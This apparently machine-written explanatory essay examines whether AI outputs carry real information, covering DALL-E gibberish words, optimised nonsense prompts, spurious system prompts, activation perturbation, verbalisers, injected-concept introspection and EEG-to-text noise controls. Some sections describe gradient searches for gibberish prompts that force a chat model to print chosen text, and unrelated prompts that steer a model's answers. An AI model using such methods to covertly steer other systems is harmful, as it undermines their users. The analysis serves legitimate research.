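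Janelle Shane tried more strings on her blog, AI Weirdness. She asked for a set of marshmallow shapes from a breakfast cereal and used three of the resulting words as new prompts. "Crammmuts" and "Hamarkys" gave only pictures of food, and "lramioicss" gave a mixture that included food, flowers and Roman ruins. These results are weak support for the hidden vocabulary, because words from pictures unrelated to food also gave food. "Loclaque", from a picture of a robot talking about language, gave plates of food. About half of the pictures for "cnlomeno", which came from a list of mammals, also showed plates of food, and the rest showed grand buildings.

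Shane's most useful comparison was "wltlttf", a garbled paint colour name from an old neural network. DALL-E 2 produced crisp pictures from it of pinecones, baby birds, sushi and a pumpkin on a keyboard. She concluded that clear pictures don't distinguish DALL-E 2's gibberish from random text, although she still guessed that the gibberish wasn't entirely random.

Suppose half of all unrelated gibberish strings give mainly food. Even if every string from a cereal picture gave food, the likelihood ratio for one such string would be only 1/0.5 = 2. Birds or insects would be stronger evidence if random strings rarely produce them, but nobody in this dispute measured how often this happens.

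### How consistent a string has to be

Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reports that Hilton's best guess about the strings was random chance. One way to read this is that the pictures from any one string are independent draws from the pool of pictures that random strings produce. Suppose that 2% of that pool shows insects. The probability that at least five out of ten pictures show insects is then about 7 in 10 million. Someone who tried 100 strings and would have been impressed by any of 50 equally rare subjects would still have only about a 0.4% chance of finding such a case, so luck of this kind can't explain the result.

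Pictures from one string aren't independent, because the model generates all of them from the same text vector. If a random string's vector lies near the one for insects, insects will keep appearing. Repeating the prompt therefore shows that the string has a stable effect, which is information about the string, but it doesn't show that the string is the model's label for insects, since many random strings may have effects just as stable.

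One way to test whether a string means something is to change the context and see whether the subject stays the same, as it does for ordinary words. This is better than requiring a fixed percentage of matching outputs, because "bat" could give animals half the time and sports equipment the other half and still be a word. The bird string keeps its subject fairly well, although Daras and Dimakis found that some changes of style turned the birds into flying insects. The insect string fails the test, since Hilton got sea creatures and rocks when he added "3D render".

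Testing the claim about captions would take a different experiment, in which people who didn't know where each string came from tried to match its pictures to the original prompt. For the claim to hold, they would have to do better than with random strings of similar letters. Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that robust strings are hard to find and took a lot of experimentation, but they don't report how many strings they tried.

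### Strings that a search has optimised

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) chose a target sentence and searched for gibberish that would make a chat model print it word for word. The search starts with 20 exclamation marks and runs for 1,000 steps. Each step uses gradients to estimate how replacing single tokens would affect the target's probability, then runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the best one. One finished prompt, which contained "Azchts", "Muham", "Wikipedia" and "Ball", made the model Vicuna print a correct-looking first sentence of an encyclopedia article about the footballer Marouane Chamakh.

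The experiment used 200 targets from each of several kinds of text, and an attempt succeeded only if the output at temperature 0 contained the exact target.

| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Opening lines of emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The search succeeded much more often on short targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% with Vicuna 7B and 71% with LLaMA 2 7B, but for targets longer than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised LLaMA 2 7B's success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%. When the targets were random strings of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

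The search can transfer information about the target into the prompt, which helps to explain these results. The models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt can hold at most 20 × log₂ 32,000, or about 299 bits. At each step, the search compares every candidate with the target. Picking the best of 256 candidates can transfer up to 8 bits, and at that maximum rate, 38 steps would fill the prompt.

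A random target of 20 tokens takes 299 bits to specify, which is all a 20-token prompt can hold. An ordinary sentence takes far fewer because the model can predict much of it from its training. This limit would also explain why longer prompts help, since 30 tokens can hold 449 bits. It can't be the whole explanation, because some of the random targets were short enough to fit easily. A model trained on ordinary text is also very unlikely to print random tokens.

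In one of the failures, the target described *Moskva* as the second and final album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna called it the second and final album by Glintshake, a Russian post-hardcore band, and added a release date and the names of two songs. The string apparently conveyed the title, the country and the form of the sentence, but the model supplied a different band.

The optimised prompts are less random than they look. On average they share about 2 of their 20 tokens with the target, although prompts that share more don't succeed significantly more often. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia", words that never occur in the targets. The search seems to have picked these tokens because they make the model more likely to produce encyclopedia-style text.

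The optimised prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the working prompts, and removing the punctuation from prompts for LLaMA 2 broke 97%. Removing a comma from a normal sentence usually makes little difference. The search only had to find one exact string that worked on one set of weights, so it didn't select for strings that still work after small changes. In contrast, Cherepanova and Zou note that the models typically respond to completely random tokens by saying that the question makes no sense, so the optimised prompts don't show how the models usually respond to gibberish.

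### Gibberish that several models can read

Some optimised strings work on models that weren't used to find them. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of a real text and inserted exclamation marks. They then changed tokens to maximise the probability that two small models would reconstruct the original. A sentence about collecting starfish became a jumble of code, punctuation and foreign words that still contained "starfish", "arms" and all three numbers from the original.

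They gave these strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. Some of the texts were simple maths problems. Others described invented entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

| Text supplied | Correct on invented facts | Correct on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with inserted symbols | 54% | 27% |
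| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |

The optimised strings did much better than the shuffled words the search started from, so the search had added information that all five models could use. But Duan and colleagues found that tokens from the original text influenced the model more than the added noise did, and that performance dropped significantly when they kept the original words out of the search. Each string is therefore closer to a damaged copy of its source than to text in a new language, and the models repair it with the help of the question.

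In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They compared the normal instructions with optimised strings and two controls, random tokens and no instructions. Llama 3 70B scored 76% on a collection of benchmarks after training on the normal instructions, 75% with the optimised strings and 63% with either control. Llama 3 8B scored 56% with the normal instructions, 55% with the optimised strings, 50% with random tokens and 52% with no instructions. The smaller model therefore reached about nine-tenths of its normal score without any information from the instructions, so its score with the optimised strings can't be credited entirely to them.

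### Gibberish system prompts

A nonsense prompt can also accompany a sensible question. Developers often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for system prompts that have nothing to do with a benchmark but raise a model's score on it. Most of their prompts are fluent English about subjects such as sealed chambers and night watches. A language model wrote 24 candidates, the researchers tested them on questions with known answers, and the best five served as patterns for the next 24. After three rounds, the researchers tested the best prompt on new questions.

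Averaged across seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.2% with the fluent prompts, 68.0% with a prompt optimiser that knew the task, and 60.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts, which gave advice such as breaking a problem into steps. OLMo-3-7B gained about 8 points over the best general-purpose prompt, but the two smallest models gained nothing.

In a further test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the researchers asked for prompts made mostly of invented tokens and symbols.

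| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | Fluent unrelated prompt | Mostly gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

In their comparison with gibberish, Batorski and colleagues give lower baselines of 28.9% for Llama and 25.6% for OLMo, and describe them as the highest scores that any general-purpose prompt achieved. But their full results include the higher scores in the table, and against those, gibberish clearly beats the baseline only for the largest model. The percentages suggest that the test had 90 questions, so that model's 14-point gain is about 13 questions, a little under two standard errors if one treats the two scores as independent. The two smallest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

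Even the gain for Qwen3.5-27B may have little to do with gibberish. The prompts could include about 20 ordinary English words and had to contain a plain-English rule for the format of the answer. The winning prompt was also selected from many candidates. The study didn't test an empty system prompt or unselected gibberish, either of which could have shown how much of the gain came from the nonsense.

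Answer format could explain much of the difference in scores between prompts. On school maths, OLMo-3-7B scored 14% with a prompt selected on medical questions, compared with 90% with one selected on the maths problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% with the medical prompt. The models could probably still do the arithmetic, but the medical prompt presumably asked for the letter of an option, while the maths benchmark expects a number. Some of the general-purpose prompts may have scored lower for similar reasons, since Qwen3.5-27B scored only 54% on school maths with one of them.

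Gibberish was also poor at conveying a specific instruction. Fluent prompts that hinted at coming first, without mentioning option A, made Qwen3.5-27B choose that option on GPQA 99.7% of the time, but the gibberish versions did so only 57% of the time. Batorski and colleagues think such precise steering requires a coherent narrative, which seems plausible given how little English the gibberish prompts contained.

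### Scrambled sentences

Experiments on scrambled text began before chat models were common. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, studied models related to BERT, which classify text instead of generating it. In one task, the models decided whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. When the researchers sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, RoBERTa kept its original answer in 79% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its confidence in its answer was still about 95%, averaged over all the ways they damaged the sentences.

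They argued that the scrambling had removed all information about the correct label, so the model was imposing meaning on nonsense. But their own results show that the words preserved a lot of information about the label, whatever their order. RoBERTa was right about 87% of the original pairs. If it kept 79% of its answers when the words were sorted, it must still have been right about at least 79 − 13 = 66% of the sorted pairs, twice the rate of guessing. Models trained only on shuffled sentences also did nearly as well on normal ones.

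People chose the right label for 35% of the damaged examples, compared with 77% of the intact sentences, although the damaged examples also included more severe damage, such as sentences reduced to one word. In the first section's terms, the model could use some information that these readers apparently could not. The problem was the model's confidence, since nothing in its output indicated that the sentence was damaged.

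Adding "invalid" as a possible answer largely fixed this. After training on damaged examples, the model recognised 97% of them and lost about 2 points of accuracy on normal sentences. Chat models can now flag invalid input in words, as the models in Cherepanova and Zou's study did with random tokens, but this also depends on training.

It is less clear whether newer models are more sensitive to word order. In experiments by Duan and colleagues, shuffling the words and adding symbols reduced GPT-4o's score from 98% to 61% on invented facts and from 95% to 25% on maths. These tasks differ from those of 2021, and the symbols may have caused some of the drop. Word order also matters more in maths. One problem says that Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice as many the year before. Shuffling the words makes it unclear which year the 86 belongs to, so an answer may be wrong because the text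 no longer contains the necessary information.

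## Perturbing and reading a language model's internal activations

Watkins gave GPT-J arbitrary vectors in place of word embeddings. Anyone with a model's weights can also insert arbitrary vectors at a later layer, or copy out the vector that a real sentence produces there and have a language model describe it. Changing the vector shows how much the output depends on it. The description should reveal what the vector represents, but a language model will describe any vector it receives, so the description may come from something other than the vector.

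The vector is the activation at one layer and one position in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, gives each layer's update, in slightly simplified notation, as

*x*^(*l*+1) = *x*^(*l*) + *attention output* + *feed-forward output*,

where the feed-forward part of a layer processes each position separately. Researchers call the running total of the embedding and these additions the residual stream.

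To perturb an activation *h*, an experimenter picks a direction *v* of length 1 and a size *α*, replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after measures the effect.

As *α* grows, the output typically changes very little at first, then sharply, and finally loses most of its connection with the original activation. Layer normalisation helps to explain the last stage, as it may for Watkins's points far from the centroid. If *v* is perpendicular to *h*, the component along *h* is 0.71 of the rescaled vector's length when *α* equals the length of *h*, 0.45 when *α* is twice that length and 0.10 when it is ten times. The vectors that made Gemma refuse questions were about twice as long as the activations, so they replaced much of the original content. A model can still write fluently after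 losing what one position represented, because the other positions in the text remain intact and later layers can draw on them.

### Plateaus around real activations

Normalisation doesn't explain why small perturbations have so little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, ran ten-token extracts from web pages through GPT-2 small and altered the activation at the last position, near the start of the network. In one version they rotated the activation towards a random one while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. By then the component along the original activation had fallen to cos 40° ≈ 0.77 and the component along the new direction had risen to sin 40° ≈ 0.64, so even a large disturbance had little effect.

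When they started from a random vector instead of a real activation, the output began to change immediately. The random vectors were drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so those two properties alone don't explain the difference.

They had predicted these plateaus from a theory about how networks store concepts. A model seems to represent each feature as a direction and to have far more features than dimensions, with perhaps 100 of 20,000 active at once. Because the directions overlap, active features create a little noise in the others, and the network needs a mechanism to suppress it. A random perturbation would spread thinly over many features, so the same mechanism would remove it. A commenter objected that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text and isn't very sensitive to small variations, whether or not it stores features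 this way. The report concedes that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual vectors.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another instead. They took the activations *A* and *B* that two prompts produce after the first layer and calculated

*d*(*α*) = ‖*F*(*A*) − *F*(*A* + *α*(*B* − *A*))‖,

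where *F* runs the remaining layers and returns the final vector, and *α* is now the fraction of the way from *A* to *B*. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The output stayed close to its starting value, jumped, and then stayed close to its final value. For a pair that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

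Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning. But they scaled every curve to end at 1, so the steady line between "mist" and "dust" could represent a very small change. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

Their results on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book extracts are firmer. The jumps became sharper as models grew and as training progressed, and randomly initialised models produced almost straight lines. The plateaus therefore come from training, and they carry information about the trained model beyond its architecture. The researchers saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

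Greedy decoding can by itself create hard borders like those Watkins found between the definitions of two words. But Janiak and colleagues measured the final vector before the model had chosen a token, so at least some of the abruptness can come from the network.

Within a plateau, altering the activation hardly changes the output, so a normal-looking output is poor evidence that the activation was normal. An activation can also be abnormal even if its components are familiar. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes activations assembled from directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned. These activations did not have plateaus like those around real activations.

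### Equal length, unequal effect

To decide whether a perturbation has an unusually large effect, researchers often compare it with a random one of the same length. This works only if the model is about equally sensitive to both directions. For small *α*, the KL divergence in nats is approximately

½ *α*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*,

where *F* is now a matrix that describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to movement in each direction from *h*. Two perturbations with the same *α* can have very different values of *v*ᵀ*Fv*.

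Suppose a model has 768-dimensional activations, as GPT-2 small does, and its output depends equally on 48 perpendicular directions and not at all on the other 720. On average, a random perturbation has 48/768, or one sixteenth, of its squared length in those 48 directions, so it has one sixteenth of the effect of an equally long perturbation that lies entirely within them.

Wes Gurnee ran into this problem in 2024 when he tested sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small. He replaced activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, which are never exact, and compared the effect with that of random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, and he called the errors pathological. In the example above, an error with only a quarter of its squared length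 in the sensitive part would have four times the effect of a random one.

Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving GPT-2's activations in uniformly random directions affected the model much less than moving them in directions based on vectors with the covariance of real activations. They used the second kind of direction as their baseline, and reported that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random one.

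This baseline had a flaw of its own, which Lee (2024) identified: the direction involved subtracting the original activation. If *r* is the random activation, moving a fraction *α* of the way towards it gives

*h* + *α*(*r* − *h*) = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αr*.

The perturbation shrinks the original activation as well as adding something new. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim used a baseline that leaves out the original activation, and the effects of autoencoder errors no longer looked abnormally large. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report, saying that baseline effects might largely explain the result about sensitive directions, without withdrawing the finding about plateaus.

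The errors are still partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. An autoencoder can therefore make systematic errors that have an ordinary effect on the output.

*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* uses a comparison that depends less on the choice of random baseline. If a network suppresses noise feature by feature, a perturbation along one feature should overcome the suppression at a smaller size than one divided among several. Contrastive directions, the differences between activations on contrasting inputs, showed this pattern in several models. Autoencoder directions showed it more weakly, and random directions did not show it. This supports the theory better than the plateaus alone, because general insensitivity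 to small changes wouldn't explain why single features and mixtures behave differently.

### Asking a model to describe an activation

Perturbing a vector shows that it matters, but not what it represents. Several methods are designed to describe what a vector represents in ordinary language. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined two of them, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

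Patchscopes runs a target model on some text and saves the activation at the last token. The experimenter then writes a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", for a model called the verbaliser. While the verbaliser processes this prompt, the experimenter replaces one of its activations with the saved activation. The remaining layers run normally, and the verbaliser continues the text. The verbaliser needs no further training if it is a copy of the target, but if it is a different model, the experimenter must first fit a mapping between the two activation spaces.

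LIT inserts the activations from every position in the original text and fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about them. Both methods resemble Watkins's experiment, except that the inserted vector comes from real text. They also share its main difficulty, which is that the verbaliser can use its own training to give a plausible answer even if it gets no information from the vector.

Li and colleagues asked whether the answers contained privileged information, which one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They began with a task from earlier work, in which the target reads about a subject such as a country and the verbaliser names a related fact, such as its currency. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, without any activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and LIT both averaged 64% over six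 kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes did worst even though it got many attempts at each question and was counted as correct if any one contained the answer.

A verbaliser might still use the activations, but only to recover the input text. To test this, they trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 64%. Different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states, so a sufficiently good verbaliser can always recover the text. A correct answer on such a task therefore shows that the activation preserved the input, but doesn't show what information the target model had about it.

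To separate the two, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. LIT then got the country right 72% of the time, although the verbaliser had never seen the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, LIT's score fell to 3%. Given the new target's activations, the verbaliser's answers matched the old, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Most of the 72% therefore came from associations that the verbaliser already had, although the score could have been mistaken for a successful reading of the target's memory.

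They also tried invented names with invented attributes, and varied which model knew the facts. The percentages below are averages over the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Only the verbaliser | 37% | 27% |

The verbaliser did about as well when the target lacked the facts as when it contained them. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a correct answer is almost no evidence that the target contains the fact. If the verbaliser were reading the facts from the target, the score in the first row would be high and the score in the last would be zero. The last two rows come from a version with at most ten possible values for each attribute, so guessing accounts for part of those scores.

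These results cover two methods and models of about 8 billion parameters. Activations can still hold information that isn't in the input. In Gemma 2, the directions for known and unknown entities reflect what the model had learned, which can't be inferred from an entity's name alone, and changing them changed the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalisers on questions that the verbaliser and the target model answer differently. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

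### High scores from networks that have learned nothing

Researchers also use language models to label the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, because there are too many to label by hand. One model reads passages in which a direction is active and writes an explanation, such as "mentions of rivers". Another model, the judge, then uses the explanation to predict where the direction is active. In a version called fuzzing, a program marks words in several passages, and the judge predicts which passages have marks on the words that activate the direction. The usual score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

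Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They trained new autoencoders for each version and scored 100 directions from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, but the random networks' scores were noticeably lower at the smallest. The result at the smallest size was in line with earlier work on one-layer models.

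Their control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, so repeated words no longer shared a vector. Scores then fell to near chance, which helps explain the high scores of the random networks. A random network starts from the same vector each time it receives the same token, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to the word "river", and the explanation "the word river" is correct. Because the network is untrained, that explanation carries information about the input text but not about anything the network has learned.

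Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks by measuring the entropy of each direction's activity across tokens. This entropy is zero for a direction that responds to a single token and higher for one that responds to many. In trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the directions there represent more abstract things. In random networks it was usually lower and didn't show the same rise. High entropy alone doesn't establish abstraction, though, since the noise control had high entropy at every layer.

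They claim only that a high average score doesn't establish success, not that autoencoders fail on trained models. The same caution applies to reconstruction accuracy. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, the reconstructions of autoencoders trained with limited computing power appeared to have stopped improving, but the directions learned in different training runs were still hardly more alike than random ones.

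### Injected concepts

A model can also describe a change to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for known concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Unlike with ordinary questions about a model's inner life, the experimenter knows the right answer. *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the experiment with open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

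Naming the concept gives information about the vector, since a random guess would almost never be right. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because a vector for oceans makes a model more likely to write about oceans whatever the question, so the word may appear without the model having registered any change. The model's claim to have noticed something is more interesting, but evaluating it requires knowing how often the model makes the same claim when nothing has been injected, and when the injected vector represents no concept.

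A random vector is the natural control for the second case, and it is a fairer one if it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the concept vector does. Matching the two vectors' lengths isn't enough. GPT-2 barely responds to many random directions, and if Claude is similar, it might fail to detect a random vector because little of it affects later layers. A low detection rate for random vectors would then be no evidence about whether the model recognises concepts.

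*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) suggests that models can identify the size of a disturbance more reliably than its content. Llama 3.1 8B matched the 20% success rate with the original question format, but its performance collapsed when the experimenters reworded the question or made it multiple choice. It still classified the injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. If the four strengths were equally common, its answers carried at least 0.64 of a possible 2 bits about *α*.

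An extension of Lindsey's work used nine concepts and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the one the model named. It was 0.62 bits, rising to 1.05 bits when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work in a language model. The reports were far from reliable, since identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. But the mutual information would have been zero if the injection had only disturbed the model at random.

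Training can improve such reports even in a small model. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to report injected concepts and then correctly reported "volcano", a concept not injected during training. The model must have learned something general about reading injected vectors, though this kind of trained detection needn't involve awareness in any richer sense.

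In a later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply, including a claim to have detected an injected thought. When they had injected nothing, the model's most probable next word was "elephant". Like a definition of the empty string, this specific answer comes from the generative prior, because the sentence needs a word there. When they injected a vector for "lightning" during the question, the model named lightning instead. The prewritten claim of detection carries no information, because the researchers wrote it, but the word that follows can.

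### J-space

The "lightning" vector came from a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced in July 2026. It looks for directions in a model's activations that make particular words more likely to appear, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activation at position *t* affects the final activation at that position or a later one, *t*′, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

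*J_ℓ* = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_*ℓ*,*t*].

To read an activation *h*, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W_U* norm(*J_ℓ h*)),

where *W_U* turns a final activation into scores for tokens. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J_ℓ* and works badly in early layers, where activations have a different format.

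The J-lens gives one direction for each token. The J-space is the set of all activations formed by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The researchers nevertheless argue that it works like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a limited store of information that many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

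Since softmax always produces a ranking, the lens returns words for every vector, even a meaningless one. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings were mostly noise. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the work, points out that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because the reader already knows the intended answer. It also reports a test of the lens on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens did not show the word until after layer 26. This test reproduced the reading in another model, but it used a single prompt and did not change any activations.

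Many of the readings would also fail Li and colleagues' text-only test. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". Neither number appears in the copied text, but anyone could predict both from the instructions. The lens does add evidence about when and where the model computes them.

The case for a special role therefore depends mainly on interventions. In one experiment, the researchers split the vector for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and rescaled both to the same length. They then used each part to try to change the item the model said it was thinking of. The new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder.

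Comparing the two parts at equal length is again doubtful. The J-space part held only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance, so the rescaling enlarged it almost four times as much as the remainder. The J-space directions also came from a search for vectors that make the model say particular words, so it's unsurprising that they do this more effectively than other vectors of the same length. Two other results reduce these worries. In the injected-thought experiment, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in any later layer, its effect on the chosen item disappeared.

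The method's construction is a weaker explanation when the output changes to a word that nobody inserted. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. A vector that only disrupted processing, or made the model say "French", would be unlikely to change the author and leave the Spanish intact.

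The replacements often failed, however. Swapping France for China should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. According to *J-Space*, these swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (about 40%) at ordinary strength and in 101 at double strength. Because some swaps worked, a country that ranks first in the lens may be the one the model is using.

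## Outputs when the evidence is missing or replaced by noise

Programs that turn brain recordings into sentences or pictures face the same difficulty as methods that put a language model's activations into words. The component that writes or draws produces something convincing whatever vector it receives. Most of these programs use a decoder to turn the recording into a code, such as a latent vector or a list of image features, and a generator to turn the code into text or an image. The generator is usually trained on far more text or images than any laboratory could pair with brain recordings. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs and programs that transcribe speech have much the same design, but take a picture or a sound instead of a brain recording.

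A one-number example shows what happens as the evidence weakens. Suppose the correct code *z* follows the standard Gaussian distribution and the recording is *x* = *z* + *noise*, where the noise has variance *s*². The decoder's best estimate of the code is

*ẑ* = *x*/(1 + *s*²),

and the recording carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/*s*²) bits about the code. At a noise variance of 1, the estimate is half of *x* and the recording carries 0.5 bits. At a variance of 9, the estimate is a tenth of *x* and the recording carries 0.08 bits. The estimate slides towards zero, the average code in training, so the output increasingly reflects the generative prior, or what the model tends to produce when the input contributes little or nothing.

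Some programs instead draw a code at random, weighting each code by its probability given the recording. Over many recordings, these draws follow the standard Gaussian distribution at every noise level. The pictures therefore look just as varied and realistic even if the recordings are useless, as with a collapsed autoencoder.

### Sentences from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research groups have reported translating these recordings into text. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a widely copied design by Wang and Ji works as well on random numbers as on EEG.

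The recordings came from ZuCo, a public dataset of EEG from volunteers reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. For each word, 840 numbers give the strength of the signal in different frequency bands while the reader's eyes rested on that word. An encoder turns these numbers into vectors, and BART, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, generates a sentence from them. No test sentence appeared in the training data. Jo and colleagues trained one copy of the model on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested both on both kinds of input.

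Earlier evaluations had used teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct previous words. The model then chooses the *i*-th token from the probabilities

*p*(*y_i* | *y**₁, …, *y**_*i*−1, *x*),

where *x* is the recording and the asterisks mark tokens of the correct sentence. This is a standard way to train language models, but nobody using such a device would have the correct sentence, so the model would have to rely on its own previous words. Under teacher forcing, a language model that ignores the recording can still guess many words. After "the United States House of", for example, it hardly needs a brain signal to choose "Representatives".

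The scores below are for BART on one combination of reading tasks. They use BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Jo and colleagues say that teacher forcing increases scores at least threefold. For models trained and tested on EEG, their tables show BLEU-1 rising by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, depending on the language model and the reading tasks. The extra points came from the correct sentence, which teacher forcing feeds to the model independently of the recording. In one example, the EEG-trained and noise-trained models returned the same ungrammatical string, with "good", "but" and "one" in the right places.

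Without teacher forcing, the outputs became fluent and often began with "He was". One volunteer read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous. The EEG-trained model produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise-trained model described a man with a politics degree from the University of Virginia. Both sentences resemble the Wikipedia biographies that the models were presumably trained on, and neither indicates that the volunteer was reading a film review.

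Another measure, the word error rate, is the number of corrections an output needs divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. BART's rate on EEG was 108%. An empty output would have scored 100%, so the invented biographies were worse than no answer by this measure.

T5, another language model in the experiment, might have used the EEG slightly. After training on EEG, it scored about one BLEU-1 point lower on noise than on EEG, for both combinations of reading tasks. However, versions trained and tested on noise came within 0.5 and 1.1 points of the EEG scores, so any information T5 extracted from the EEG improved its scores very little.

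A noise test can also produce a large difference. *NeuSpeech* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. The recordings came from people listening to speech. Without teacher forcing, the model scored about 58 on BLEU-1 with MEG input and 0 with Gaussian noise, for which it wrote almost nothing. Wang and Ji's system scored 9 on the same MEG recordings.

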